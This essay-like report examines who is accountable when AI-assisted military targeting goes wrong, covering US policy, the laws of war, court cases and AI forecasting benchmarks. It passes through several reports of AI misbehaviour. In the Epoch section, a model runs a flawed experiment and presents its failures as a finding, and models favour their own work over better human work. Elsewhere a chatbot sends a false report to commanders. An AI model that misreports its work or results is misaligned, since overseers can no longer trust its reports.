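When responsibility for an automated system's failure is hard to trace, people often blame the human operator closest to the accident. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the operator may similarly absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

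One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a control-room light suggested that it had closed, because the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. Many people blamed operator error, although the designers had given the operators a misleading display.

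The nearest person can also be at fault. In 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was streaming a television show on a phone. Federal investigators blamed the driver's inattention, but also found that Uber had assessed the risks poorly and done too little to keep its drivers attentive. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

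Watching a screen for hours in case a car makes a rare mistake is the kind of task that Bainbridge thought people were bad at. This makes the driver less to blame, though still partly to blame, and Uber more so, because it could have known this when it designed the job.

The same danger exists in targeting. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Minab Revisited* (2026) argues that a person must remain accountable at the point of approval. That is sensible, but if accountability exists only at that point, the organisation can set an impossible workload and then punish the officer who could not manage it. Before blaming an operator, an inquiry should ask whether a competent person with the same time, information and freedom to refuse would have noticed the error.

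### The people who fit the system in

Inquiries into failures tend to blame "design faults" or "user error". In *Integrators at War*, Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025) argue that this overlooks the integrators, who fit a system into an organisation. They decide how the software connects to existing databases, what users see and how users learn to interpret it. Developers often know little about military work, and senior officers often know little about the software, so integrators have to understand both.

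Müller and colleagues argue that cryptography usually fails where people use it, and their historical example is Japanese naval code in the Second World War. In 1942 American codebreakers suspected that "AF" stood for Midway, so the Americans broadcast a false message that the island was short of water. The Japanese soon reported that AF was short of water. Müller and colleagues argue that better training would have taught the Japanese to change their codewords.

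Their main concern is software that advises leaders on whether to go to war. Such software is even harder to integrate because nobody can find out what would have happened if a country had not gone to war, whereas a code has failed if the enemy reads the message. Much of the argument also applies to targeting, although armies can sometimes learn what they hit.

Integrators often lack the power to act on what they know. Senior users can overrule them or end their contracts, which gives integrators a reason to keep quiet. Müller and colleagues recommend mandatory training, better contract terms, clear documentation and minimum standards for integrators' responsibilities. Better contract terms matter as much as the standards, because an integrator who is responsible for a safe release but cannot stop an unsafe one is another moral crumple zone.

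### A drilling rig mistaken for a launcher

Blame can depend on details that the final report leaves out. In an invented example, a company develops software that finds mobile missile launchers in drone video. In the company's tests, the label "launcher" is correct 97 per cent of the time in open desert but only 70 per cent of the time in towns, where there are more large trucks. The company gives the army both figures.

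An integrator connects the software to the army's targeting map. She wants the screen to show a different figure for each kind of terrain, but the colonel in charge wants one number. She gives in, displays 97 per cent everywhere and puts the 70 per cent in an appendix. She also adds an alert for vehicles that move like launchers. The alert examines only vehicles the software has already labelled, and she doesn't tell anyone this.

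Months later the software labels a truck in a market town as a launcher, and the movement alert appears as well. An analyst with ten minutes for each case looks at a blurred image, finds nothing that contradicts the label and writes "launcher, confirmed by two sources". The truck stays parked all afternoon. The commander reads the report and orders a strike, which kills four people who were drilling a well.

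| | What they knew | What they could stop | What they owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The software was much less reliable in towns | Delivery without a prominent warning | Full test records and a correction |
| Integrator | The displayed figure was wrong for towns, and the alert depended on the label | The hidden dependence, and perhaps the release | An account of both choices, including the colonel's order |
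| Analyst | The image was blurred | The words "confirmed by two sources" | An honest account of what the check involved |
| Commander | Software had helped to identify the truck, and there was time to look again | The strike | An explanation to the families and a review of similar strikes |

If this commander, like the one in the earlier example, thought a wrong strike 20 times as bad as a missed one, the missing figure was decisive. The threshold for striking would be 20/21, or just over 95 per cent, which the displayed 97 per cent met but the true 70 per cent would not have. At 70 per cent, a strike makes sense only if hitting the wrong truck is less than about 2.3 times as bad as missing a launcher.

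The integrator probably deserves more blame for the alert than for the figure. She objected to the single figure and a superior overruled her, but nobody stopped her from explaining that the two signals were not independent. The colonel shares the blame for the figure, although he never handled the report and an inquiry that followed only the chain of approvals could easily miss him.

The developer tested the software properly and reported the result, so it may have done most of its duty. It is more at fault if it knew that customers seldom read appendices. The analyst made a mistake by calling the two signals "sources" without finding out where they came from. The analyst couldn't have investigated thoroughly in ten minutes, but could have written "unconfirmed".

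The commander had the most power over the outcome, although she knew the least about the software. She might have saved the drillers by asking how often the software was wrong in towns and whether the two sources were independent. The truck was parked all afternoon, so she had time to ask. Each of these people can be held responsible for something, so there is no responsibility gap in this case.

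Suppose the software had been 97 per cent accurate in towns too, a second drone had independently confirmed the label, and the rig had looked like a launcher even in a clear image. The drillers would still have died, but perhaps nobody would have been at fault. The commander would still owe the families an explanation, and the army should probably compensate them. This version comes closest to a responsibility gap, and it could equally have happened with a human spotter.

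### State responsibility

International law can hold a state responsible without finding an individual guilty. Under rules that the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, a state is responsible for breaches of international law by its armed forces, even when soldiers exceed their orders. It must make full reparation for those breaches. If a strike breaches international law, the state cannot avoid responsibility by blaming a supplier's software, because its own forces chose to rely on the software and carried out the strike.

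Responsibility still requires a breach. If the army in the invented case had taken every feasible precaution to verify the target, it might not have broken any rule, despite the deaths. But it skipped checks, which makes a breach much more likely.

The greater difficulty is finding a court, since states can usually be sued internationally only if they have consented. After the *Vincennes* shot down Flight 655 in 1988, Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice, relying partly on a 1955 treaty between the two countries. They settled in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without admitting liability. The United States announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2018, so Iran could not use it to bring a case about Minab.

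### Commanders and war crimes

Command responsibility makes a superior criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes. As Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, explains, it has three elements:

1. The superior had effective control over the subordinates.
2. She knew about their crimes or, in the case of a military commander before the International Criminal Court, should have known.
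3. She failed to take necessary and reasonable measures.

Some legal scholars have proposed applying the doctrine of command responsibility to autonomous weapons by treating the weapon as the commander's subordinate. Spadaro rejects this because the doctrine concerns a relationship between people, in which the superior can train, discipline and punish the subordinate. A machine also cannot have the state of mind that a crime requires, so there would be no crime for the commander to answer for.

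The same difficulty arises in the drilling-rig case even though the subordinate is human. The analyst made an honest mistake, which is probably not a war crime, so the commander cannot be guilty of failing to prevent one. She might be liable for her own order, but only if she had the necessary state of mind.

Rona (2026), in *The Iranian School Strike*, points out that not every violation of the laws of war is a war crime. The Rome Statute makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians. A commander who sincerely believes that a drilling rig is a launcher does not intend to attack civilians. The Statute excuses a mistake of fact if the person therefore lacked the required state of mind, and it does not explicitly require the mistake to be reasonable.

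There are good reasons for this rule. Soldiers have to act on uncertain information, and a war-crimes conviction is a very severe punishment for a sincere error. But the rule can also reward ignorance. A commander who never asks about the error rate is safer from prosecution than one who asks, learns that it is 30 per cent and strikes anyway.

This is more troubling when there are many strikes. The commander who approved 200 strikes at a 5 per cent error rate could be almost certain that some would hit the wrong target. But a court would normally judge each attack separately, and she was 95 per cent sure of each target.

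Some courts have accepted recklessness, meaning that a person consciously took an unjustified risk. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that a reckless attack on civilians could count as "wilful". A commander who knew about the 30 per cent error rate and struck without checking might meet that standard, but one who was merely careless would not.

*Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) argues that the use of systems such as Lavender is creating an "accountability chasm". Some lawyers would close it with strict liability, which requires no proof of a guilty mind. Scharf and Bazzy would instead have judges adapt command responsibility and accessory liability, which covers people who help others commit crimes. This would be fairer than strict liability to a commander who had taken proper care. But accessory liability would be hard to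 apply to developers, because the Rome Statute generally requires that the helper acted in order to facilitate the crime. A company that sells software for finding launchers can argue that its purpose was lawful.

### Suing the contractor

Victims have a reason to sue the company that made the software, because states are usually immune from suits in foreign courts. The United States allows some claims against itself in its own courts, but not claims arising from its forces' combatant activities in wartime. US courts have extended part of this protection to contractors. Relatives of people who died on Flight 655 sued the United States and companies that helped build the *Vincennes*'s Aegis system, and a federal appeals court ruled against them in 1992. It held that in combat, neither the military nor its suppliers owe a duty of reasonable care to the people the military directs force against.

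In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court also gave contractors a defence against claims about faulty designs. The case concerned a Marine helicopter pilot who drowned because he could not get out through the escape hatch. A manufacturer is protected if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the manufacturer warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

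The developer in the drilling-rig case could probably use this defence, since it had disclosed the 70 per cent figure. If it had hidden the figure, its position would be much weaker. It is less clear how "reasonably precise specifications" apply to a trained model, because the government may approve an accuracy target without anyone specifying how the model should tell a launcher from a drilling rig.

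Contractors sometimes lose in court. In November 2024, a US jury ordered the contractor CACI to pay $42 million to three Iraqis whom US forces had held at Abu Ghraib prison, for its part in a conspiracy to mistreat them. CACI appealed. The case had begun in 2008, and it concerned deliberate abuse of prisoners, which is very different from an honest error in a target detector.

The government is often better placed than the victims to hold a contractor to account. It can enforce its contract, and if a company knowingly lied about test results to get paid, the government can sue under the False Claims Act for up to three times its losses. But any money recovered would go mainly to the government, and an army that had ignored the company's warnings would have little reason to bring such a case.

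## What do laws and official rules require?

After a strike goes wrong, courts and investigators usually ask who was at fault. Some rules apply earlier, when an army buys software, an analyst writes a report or an officer approves a target. The United States has published several of these rules and changed some of the most important in 2026. The strictest rules cover weapons, so software that only finds or recommends targets has to meet far fewer requirements.

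### Weapons that select targets

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It binds the whole department, including the armed services and combatant commands, but not the CIA. It covers a weapon's design, purchase, testing and use. Its best-known requirement is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Washington think tank CNAS (2023) notes that this phrase has been central to the US position in UN talks.

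Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive explains neither what level of human judgment is appropriate nor who decides. US officials had defended the word "appropriate" in a 2018 paper, arguing that no single level suits every weapon. They have a point, because a ship's crew may have seconds to stop a salvo of missiles, while a commander can study a building for weeks. But a standard this flexible is hard to enforce, because an inspector could not use it to decide whether 20 seconds per target is too little.

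Developers must also test a weapon against opponents who adapt to it. If the weapon cannot finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended, it must stop or request input from the operator. The controls must be easy for trained operators to understand, and the relevant staff must be able to audit the data sources.

Three senior officials must also review and approve autonomous weapons, which operate with the human out of the loop, before formal development and again before the military fields them. Some weapons are exempt, including supervised systems that defend bases or ships against sudden attacks by missiles and other equipment. A Patriot battery guarding a base would probably qualify, although Patriot's automated classifications contributed to two fatal errors in 2003. The deputy defense secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need. In 2019, a Pentagon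 spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed the review. A law passed in December 2025 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon official who said the department maintains in the directive that a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive does not require this, and CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the 2023 revision that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in the policy. The senior review exists because the Pentagon may want weapons that attack without a person approving each target.

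The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline for the update passed on 3 September, but the January 2023 version still appears to be the latest public text.

### Software that only recommends

The directive excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". It therefore doesn't seem to cover a program that labels launchers, ranks them and proposes an aircraft to attack them, even if it covers the missile used in the attack.

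The boundary between weapon systems and other software is not completely clear. The US military's dictionary defines a weapon system broadly, as a weapon together with the related equipment, staff and services it needs. Someone could argue that a software platform becomes related equipment once it sends an approved target straight to a weapon, as Palantir's has done in trials. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the directive's definitions instead of replacing them. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the software "kill chain", which connects the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. CSIS accepts that this would require a new definition, which suggests that the present one does not cover such software.

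A new definition would bring Maven under the directive's requirements for testing and controls, but it might not trigger the senior review. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected, and an officer's approval formally counts as selection. The same exemption already applies to many guided missiles. Software can therefore propose a target, an officer can approve it in 20 seconds and a missile can hit it, without either the software or the missile having gone through the senior review.

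The Pentagon's AI ethics principles, adopted in 2020, apply to software that is not a weapon. They require explicit, well-defined uses, staff who understand the technology, and a way to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. But they don't set a minimum accuracy or create an approval step. Their future is uncertain. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, writes that an order from Defense Secretary Hegseth in January 2026 implied that the Pentagon would reassess its earlier restraints.

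### Rules for intelligence reports

Intelligence Community Directive 203, the *Analytic Standards* that ODNI issued in 2015, binds the US intelligence agencies when they write and deliver analysis. Analysts must separate evidence from judgment, describe the quality and credibility of their sources, explain their uncertainty and consider alternatives. The directive makes no exception for text that software has drafted, so the CIA's AI-generated report should have had to meet the same standards. ODNI has not publicly withdrawn the directive.

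The directive's seven probability terms are too broad for some decisions. An analyst would call the earlier yard with two flags "very likely" to be hostile, but the same term could apply to a yard whose probability of being hostile is below even the less cautious commander's threshold of 83 per cent.

A more serious limitation is that the standards apply only to analytic reports. A red box on a map or a risk score beside a name probably doesn't count as one, so the directive wouldn't require anyone to explain how uncertain it is. A separate standard covers material from open sources and, according to Federal News Network, includes instructions for citing AI-generated reporting.

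Officials signed Directive 505, which deals with AI itself, on 17 January 2025, three days before President Trump took office. The new administration kept it, with technical amendments to reflect the repeal of an earlier order on diversity, according to ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The original text of ODNI's *ICD 505* requires the intelligence agencies to "govern, manage, and oversee AI" while speeding up its adoption. For agencies inside a larger department, it does not cover AI that the department supplies unless that AI is used for intelligence or runs on intelligence networks. A Pentagon tool for booking travel would therefore usually be exempt, but one that analyses intercepts for an intelligence agency would be covered.

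ODNI's official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still included Directive 505 in April 2026. The directive's status since June is less certain because NSPM-11 cancelled the previous administration's memorandum on AI "and associated guidance", without listing that guidance, and directed agencies to make their other policies consistent with the new memorandum.

One further rule is more durable because it is in a statute, which a president cannot cancel by memorandum. PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §3334m* summarises the law, which requires the director of national intelligence to set policies on testing AI, documenting audits and tracking linked systems when a model changes. According to Congress.wiki, each intelligence agency must also name a chief AI officer. Tracking linked systems could help expose hidden dependence between two signals, like the one in the drilling-rig example. However,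 the law leaves most of the detail to the director.

In *Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics for the Intelligence Community*, U.S. intelligence agencies promise to temper "technological guidance with the application of human judgment", especially where an action could deprive people of constitutional rights. These principles guide staff but do not specify who must check what.

### The rule on reports written by AI

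For about 19 months, the United States had rules written specifically for AI in decision support. In October 2024, President Biden signed NSM-25, a memorandum titled *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2024). An accompanying framework bound the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, whether or not the software was part of a weapon.

Two of its prohibitions would have mattered for the cases described earlier. Agencies could not use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained people. They also could not distribute intelligence reports based solely on AI output without clearly telling readers so.

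The second prohibition was still formally in force when the chatbot's false report about the Chinese ship reached US commanders. If the report rested solely on the chatbot's output, the analyst probably broke the rule. A warning might have led someone to check the report before aircraft took off. But the word "solely" left a large loophole. An analyst who added a paragraph from another source could have argued that the report no longer needed a warning, even if that paragraph had nothing to do with nuclear weapons.

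In June 2026, NSPM-11 replaced NSM-25 and "associated guidance", which almost certainly includes the framework, though NSPM-11 does not name it. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls NSM-25 outdated and says it burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and encouraged dependence on single vendors. EPIC, a US privacy group, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that the new memorandum gives agencies little information on how to protect people's rights.

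NSPM-11 requires agencies to test their AI and to be able to monitor and correct it, but its public text contains no equivalent of the two prohibitions. It makes commanders and agency heads "responsible and accountable" for obligations concerning free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and Americans' civil liberties. That passage does not mention targeting errors abroad, although the laws of war still apply to them.

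The memorandum also ordered a classified annex and a new policy on governing AI in national security systems, both within 90 days. Either could restore the lost rules. If the annex restores them, the public will have no way to check whether officers follow them.

### Proposals in Congress

The annual defence act passed in December 2025, before the war with Iran, contained nearly two dozen provisions on AI, according to the Institute for Law & AI. It requires the Pentagon to set up a committee on advanced AI and develop a standard way of assessing the models it uses. The act mostly requires the Pentagon to write standards and does not set them itself.

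Since the war began, members of Congress have proposed more specific rules. Liang reports that on 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the next defence act that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. Systems would have to let people supervise and stop them, and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon would also have to record failures and near misses.

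Such records would have been useful after Minab, because the public still does not know what the final reviewers looked at. But they would be less useful without people to examine them, and the draft gives much of the testing work to the Pentagon's operational test office, whose proposed budget the Pentagon has cut by two-thirds. It is also unclear how far the draft would apply to software that only recommends targets.

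The draft would also require systems to let commanders exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. Senator Mark Kelly had proposed a provision with this aim (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). The phrase makes clear that someone must answer for a strike, but it does not ensure that this person has time to check the target, so on its own it could create another moral crumple zone.

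The draft is firmer on nuclear weapons and would forbid the use of AI in any decision to launch or detonate one. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed also banning AI from nuclear targeting, but the committee did not include that, so the draft would still allow AI to help choose what a nuclear weapon would hit.

The House Armed Services Committee's version is shorter and gives the Pentagon more discretion. It includes sections on updating the policy for autonomous and AI-enabled systems and on reporting AI incidents. Neither version had become law by early December 2026.

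On 16 September, witnesses at a congressional hearing addressed the gap more directly. They warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control, because AI leaves them less time to intervene, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Critics told Oliverio that the concern extended beyond weapons that select and attack targets. This fits the evidence on reviewers, but a hearing creates no obligations.

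### May a supplier limit what a government does?

In 2026 a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic raised the question of whether a supplier may restrict military use of its model. The Pentagon was using Anthropic's model, Claude, on classified networks under terms that ruled out its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. On 9 January Hegseth ordered that vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop the two limits.

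In late February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label intended for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage US systems. Liang calls the Pentagon's actions against a prominent US technology company unprecedented.

The Pentagon appeals to democratic authority. Voters can remove a president and Congress can question a general, but neither has any say over a company's terms of service. An aircraft manufacturer does not choose which missions its aircraft fly. A company could also endanger troops by disabling, during a battle, a model they relied on. Pentagon officials added that they did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, and that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal.

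Anthropic replied that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person. It also argued that the law had not kept up with surveillance, because agencies can lawfully buy scattered data about Americans and AI can combine it into detailed profiles. It said it had never tried to interfere in particular operations.

The Pentagon has a strong argument against a company being able to switch off a model during a war. Its argument is weaker against limits that both sides accepted in a contract, since the government knew the terms and could have bought another model. The drawback of Anthropic's position is that if every supplier set its own limits, what an army could do would depend partly on which company had won the contract, and the public would have little influence over that.

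Neither of Anthropic's limits would have stopped Claude from ranking targets for a person to approve. "Any lawful use" would not stop it either, since it makes the law the only limit, and the law has very few specific rules for software that recommends targets. The companies and the Pentagon were therefore arguing mainly about peripheral uses, while both sides accepted the use that mattered most in Iran.

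Anthropic sued, and the first rulings differed. On 26 March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation under another statute while it considered the case. Both interim rulings concerned how the government had treated Anthropic, and neither decided what limits a supplier may put in a contract.

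In practice, NSPM-11 gives suppliers much less room to insist on such limits. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable, degrade or block an AI system that US forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), by the US law firm Crowell & Moring, interprets this as an order to end contracts with companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

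The text is narrower than that reading because it forbids a company to have the *capability* to prevent use, which clearly covers a remote off switch. A written promise not to use a model for surveillance does not disable the model, so a lawyer could argue that it is still allowed. Few companies are likely to test this, since they would risk losing their contracts. Either the company or the government can still decline to make a deal.

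Suppliers also keep a kind of authority that contract terms do not control. Park found that before any customer uses a model, its maker's training can narrow the advice it gives. NSPM-11 bars ideological bias and unapproved changes, but an agency would need thorough tests to discover what advice the original training had ruled out.

### Europe, the United Nations and China

The EU's AI Act has binding rules on human oversight, but Article 2 exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption depends on what the AI is used for, not who uses it, so it can cover a private contractor using a tool for defence but not an army using the same tool to screen job applicants.

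For high-risk civilian systems, by contrast, the Act requires designs that help overseers stay aware of automation bias. If a system identifies someone remotely from their face, two competent people must generally confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. No such rule applies when a European army uses a face match to choose a target. The National Law Review (2026) reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that the EU has postponed the civilian duties to December 2027 and August 2028, so they are not yet in force.

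The United States launched the 2023 *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which more than 50 countries have endorsed, but not China or Russia. It covers decision support as well as weapons. Endorsing states say they will train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. This addresses the problem much more directly than Directive 3000.09 does, but the declaration is not legally binding and nobody checks compliance.

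UN talks on autonomous weapons have continued in Geneva for more than a decade, under a treaty on conventional weapons. They have produced guiding principles, including one that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because accountability cannot pass to machines. No treaty on autonomous weapons is in force. The talks work by consensus, so a few military powers can hold up an agreement. Their working definition covers only weapons that can select and attack a target without human intervention, so a treaty based on it might ban or restrict such weapons without affecting Lavender or Maven.

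In November 2024, the United States and China published summaries of a meeting in Lima that affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, did not find that agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

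Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that China said it and the United States should keep AI "always under human control". Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Even a written promise of human involvement would have been easy to keep, because an officer who spent only seconds approving each target would satisfy it.

### The steps that no specific rule covers

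The laws of war apply to every strike, whatever software an army uses. They require armies to take all feasible precautions, but that duty does not specify how accurate a detector must be or how much time a reviewer needs. Armies also have internal targeting procedures, some of them secret. The table shows the main public US rules, as of December 2026, that address each step more specifically.

| Step | Main public rules | What they leave open |
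|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to watch | Surveillance and privacy law, mostly protecting Americans | Which places the software neglects |
| Detecting and labelling | General duties to test AI | Minimum accuracy, and whether users see error rates |
| Writing an assessment | Directive 203 | Scores and labels that never become a report |
| Ranking and recommending | General AI principles only | Cut-off scores, the order of the list and what it omits |
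| Approving a target | The laws of war | Time per target, workload and independent evidence |
| Using the weapon | Directive 3000.09 | What level of human judgment is "appropriate" |

The largest gap in the rules concerns systems that rank and recommend. No public US rule requires the person who sets a cut-off score to record the choice, justify it or get a senior officer's approval. By contrast, senior officials would normally have to approve a new missile twice if it selected its own targets.

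Warnings can also get lost as information passes from one step to the next. Directive 203 might require an analyst to write that a conclusion is uncertain, but no public rule ensures that this warning reaches the targeting map.

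## Would more accurate or faster AI make human judgment unnecessary?

Most rules on automated intelligence systems assume that a person should stay involved. If software judged evidence better than the people reviewing its conclusions, keeping them involved could lead to deaths, because they would sometimes overrule the software when it was right. Speed is another reason to delegate, because some attacks are over before anyone can read a report about them.

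### Formulas and experts

The case for delegation is older than AI. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of predicting outcomes such as whether a patient would recover or a prisoner would reoffend. Either an expert studied the case and formed an opinion, or someone put a few facts into a formula fitted to past cases. In all but one of the about 20 studies Meehl found, the formula did at least as well as the experts.

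William Grove and four colleagues repeated the comparison in 2000 with 136 studies from medicine and psychology. Formulas and other mechanical methods were about 10 per cent more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the analysis, they did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, while experts did substantially better in 6 to 16 per cent. The advantage held regardless of how experienced the experts were.

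One reason is that a formula gives the same answer to the same facts every time. Its weights also come from what happened in earlier cases. Philip Tetlock found a similar pattern in political and economic forecasting, a field much closer to intelligence. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), 284 experts made forecasts over many years, and simple extrapolation from past trends did better on average than the experts did.

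Meehl also described the best argument for letting people overrule a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90 per cent chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but his doctor says he has just broken his leg. Anyone sensible would ignore the formula. But "Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment" (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989), a review of the research, found that experts who could overrule a formula usually did worse than the formula alone, because they identified too many exceptions. A language model can also consider facts like the broken leg, so people are losing part of their advantage over formulas.

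These studies strongly support using software where there are many similar past cases and nobody is faking the data. They are weaker evidence about rare events and deceptive enemies, which make trust hard to automate. They also address only how likely something is, so a commander still has to judge how bad each mistake would be.

### AI forecasters in 2026

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares how well AI systems, the public and superforecasters predict world events. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The benchmark uses two kinds of questions, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Market questions come from forecasting and betting sites, and software generates dataset questions from databases on subjects such as armed conflict and share prices. The events have not happened yet, so a model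 cannot have memorised the answers.

A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25, and one who always gives 80 per cent to the outcome that occurs scores 0.04.

| Test | Superforecasters | Best AI |
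|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, 2024 | 0.096 | 0.122 |
| ForecastBench market questions, spring 2026 | 0.039 | 0.059 |
| Two earlier ForecastBench rounds, tested afterwards | 0.111 | 0.108 |

Each row uses different questions, so scores are comparable only within a row. The first row comes from *Foresight Arena* (2026), which also reports a score of 0.121 for the general public, almost the same as that of the best AI at the time. The second comes from Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026). Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result. The third comes from *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, which warns that a model tested after the event may find articles that reveal the answer.

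By July 2026 the accuracy gap between AI models and superforecasters had closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found that the results were more consistent with equal accuracy than with an AI lead. If Cassi AI's system were as accurate as the superforecasters, a difference at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance about 41 per cent of the time. For two xAI systems, the figures were 16 and 15 per cent.

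Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters made their predictions in a single round in 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving since then and answer different questions. The benchmark adjusts for difficulty, but this adds uncertainty. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that many questions depend heavily on data and that developers can enter several attempts. These are fair criticisms of the exact ranking. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which would answer the first criticism.

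Other data put AI slightly behind the best human forecasters. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* extrapolated from results on the forecasting site Metaculus and estimated that the best AI systems would score about 31, compared with 36 for top professionals, where higher is better. But an intelligence agency has thousands of questions and few forecasters that good, so for most questions the alternative to AI is an ordinary analyst or nobody.

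A more serious limitation is that, on market questions, the systems are given the current market price, which already combines many people's opinions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined 527 ForecastBench entrants and found that 442 of them did worse than the price they were given. After a correction for the number of tests, none did better, including the superforecasters. A program that copied the price would therefore have ranked near the top. No such price exists for whether launchers will leave a particular yard, so an agency should test its software on such questions before relying on the public scores.

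Agencies also cannot get many independent opinions by asking several models. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) had seven models forecast football matches. The best model matched the bookmakers, scoring 0.497 against their 0.498 on a three-outcome version of the Brier score. But the models' probabilities had an average correlation of 0.943. Good forecasters should agree to some extent about the same teams, but when they agree this closely, a seventh model adds very little to the first.

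### Deciding what matters

ForecastBench questions are already written and have a deadline and a clear answer, whereas analysts usually have to work out what to ask and which of their findings a commander needs to hear. Epoch AI tested something closer to an analyst's job by giving models tasks from its own staff's work, such as planning research, analysing data and drafting short articles.

According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the first results, in October 2026, covered six models and 11 tasks. Epoch graded the output against the standards it applies to employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of those standards on average. They did better on well-defined work such as coding than on tasks that needed judgment.

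One of GPT-6 Astra's mistakes would be dangerous in intelligence work. In a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An analyst who made the same mistake might see no signal from a broken sensor and report that the enemy had left.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six newer models and found that none met Epoch's employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a problem for anyone who wants models to check other models.

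The test was small, one organisation both set the standards and graded the work, and capable people from elsewhere might also fail parts of it. The models are also improving quickly. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82 per cent in November, 17 points above the best score in October, if the two rounds are comparable. Epoch had already dropped a chart-making task from the October test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step.

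Progress on open-ended research looks slower. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked models to invent a machine-learning technique as good as one that people had recently published. The best attempts achieved at most 15 per cent of the published technique's improvement. An agency could therefore reasonably delegate many forecasts now while people still choose the questions and decide what to report.

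### Nuclear crises between language models

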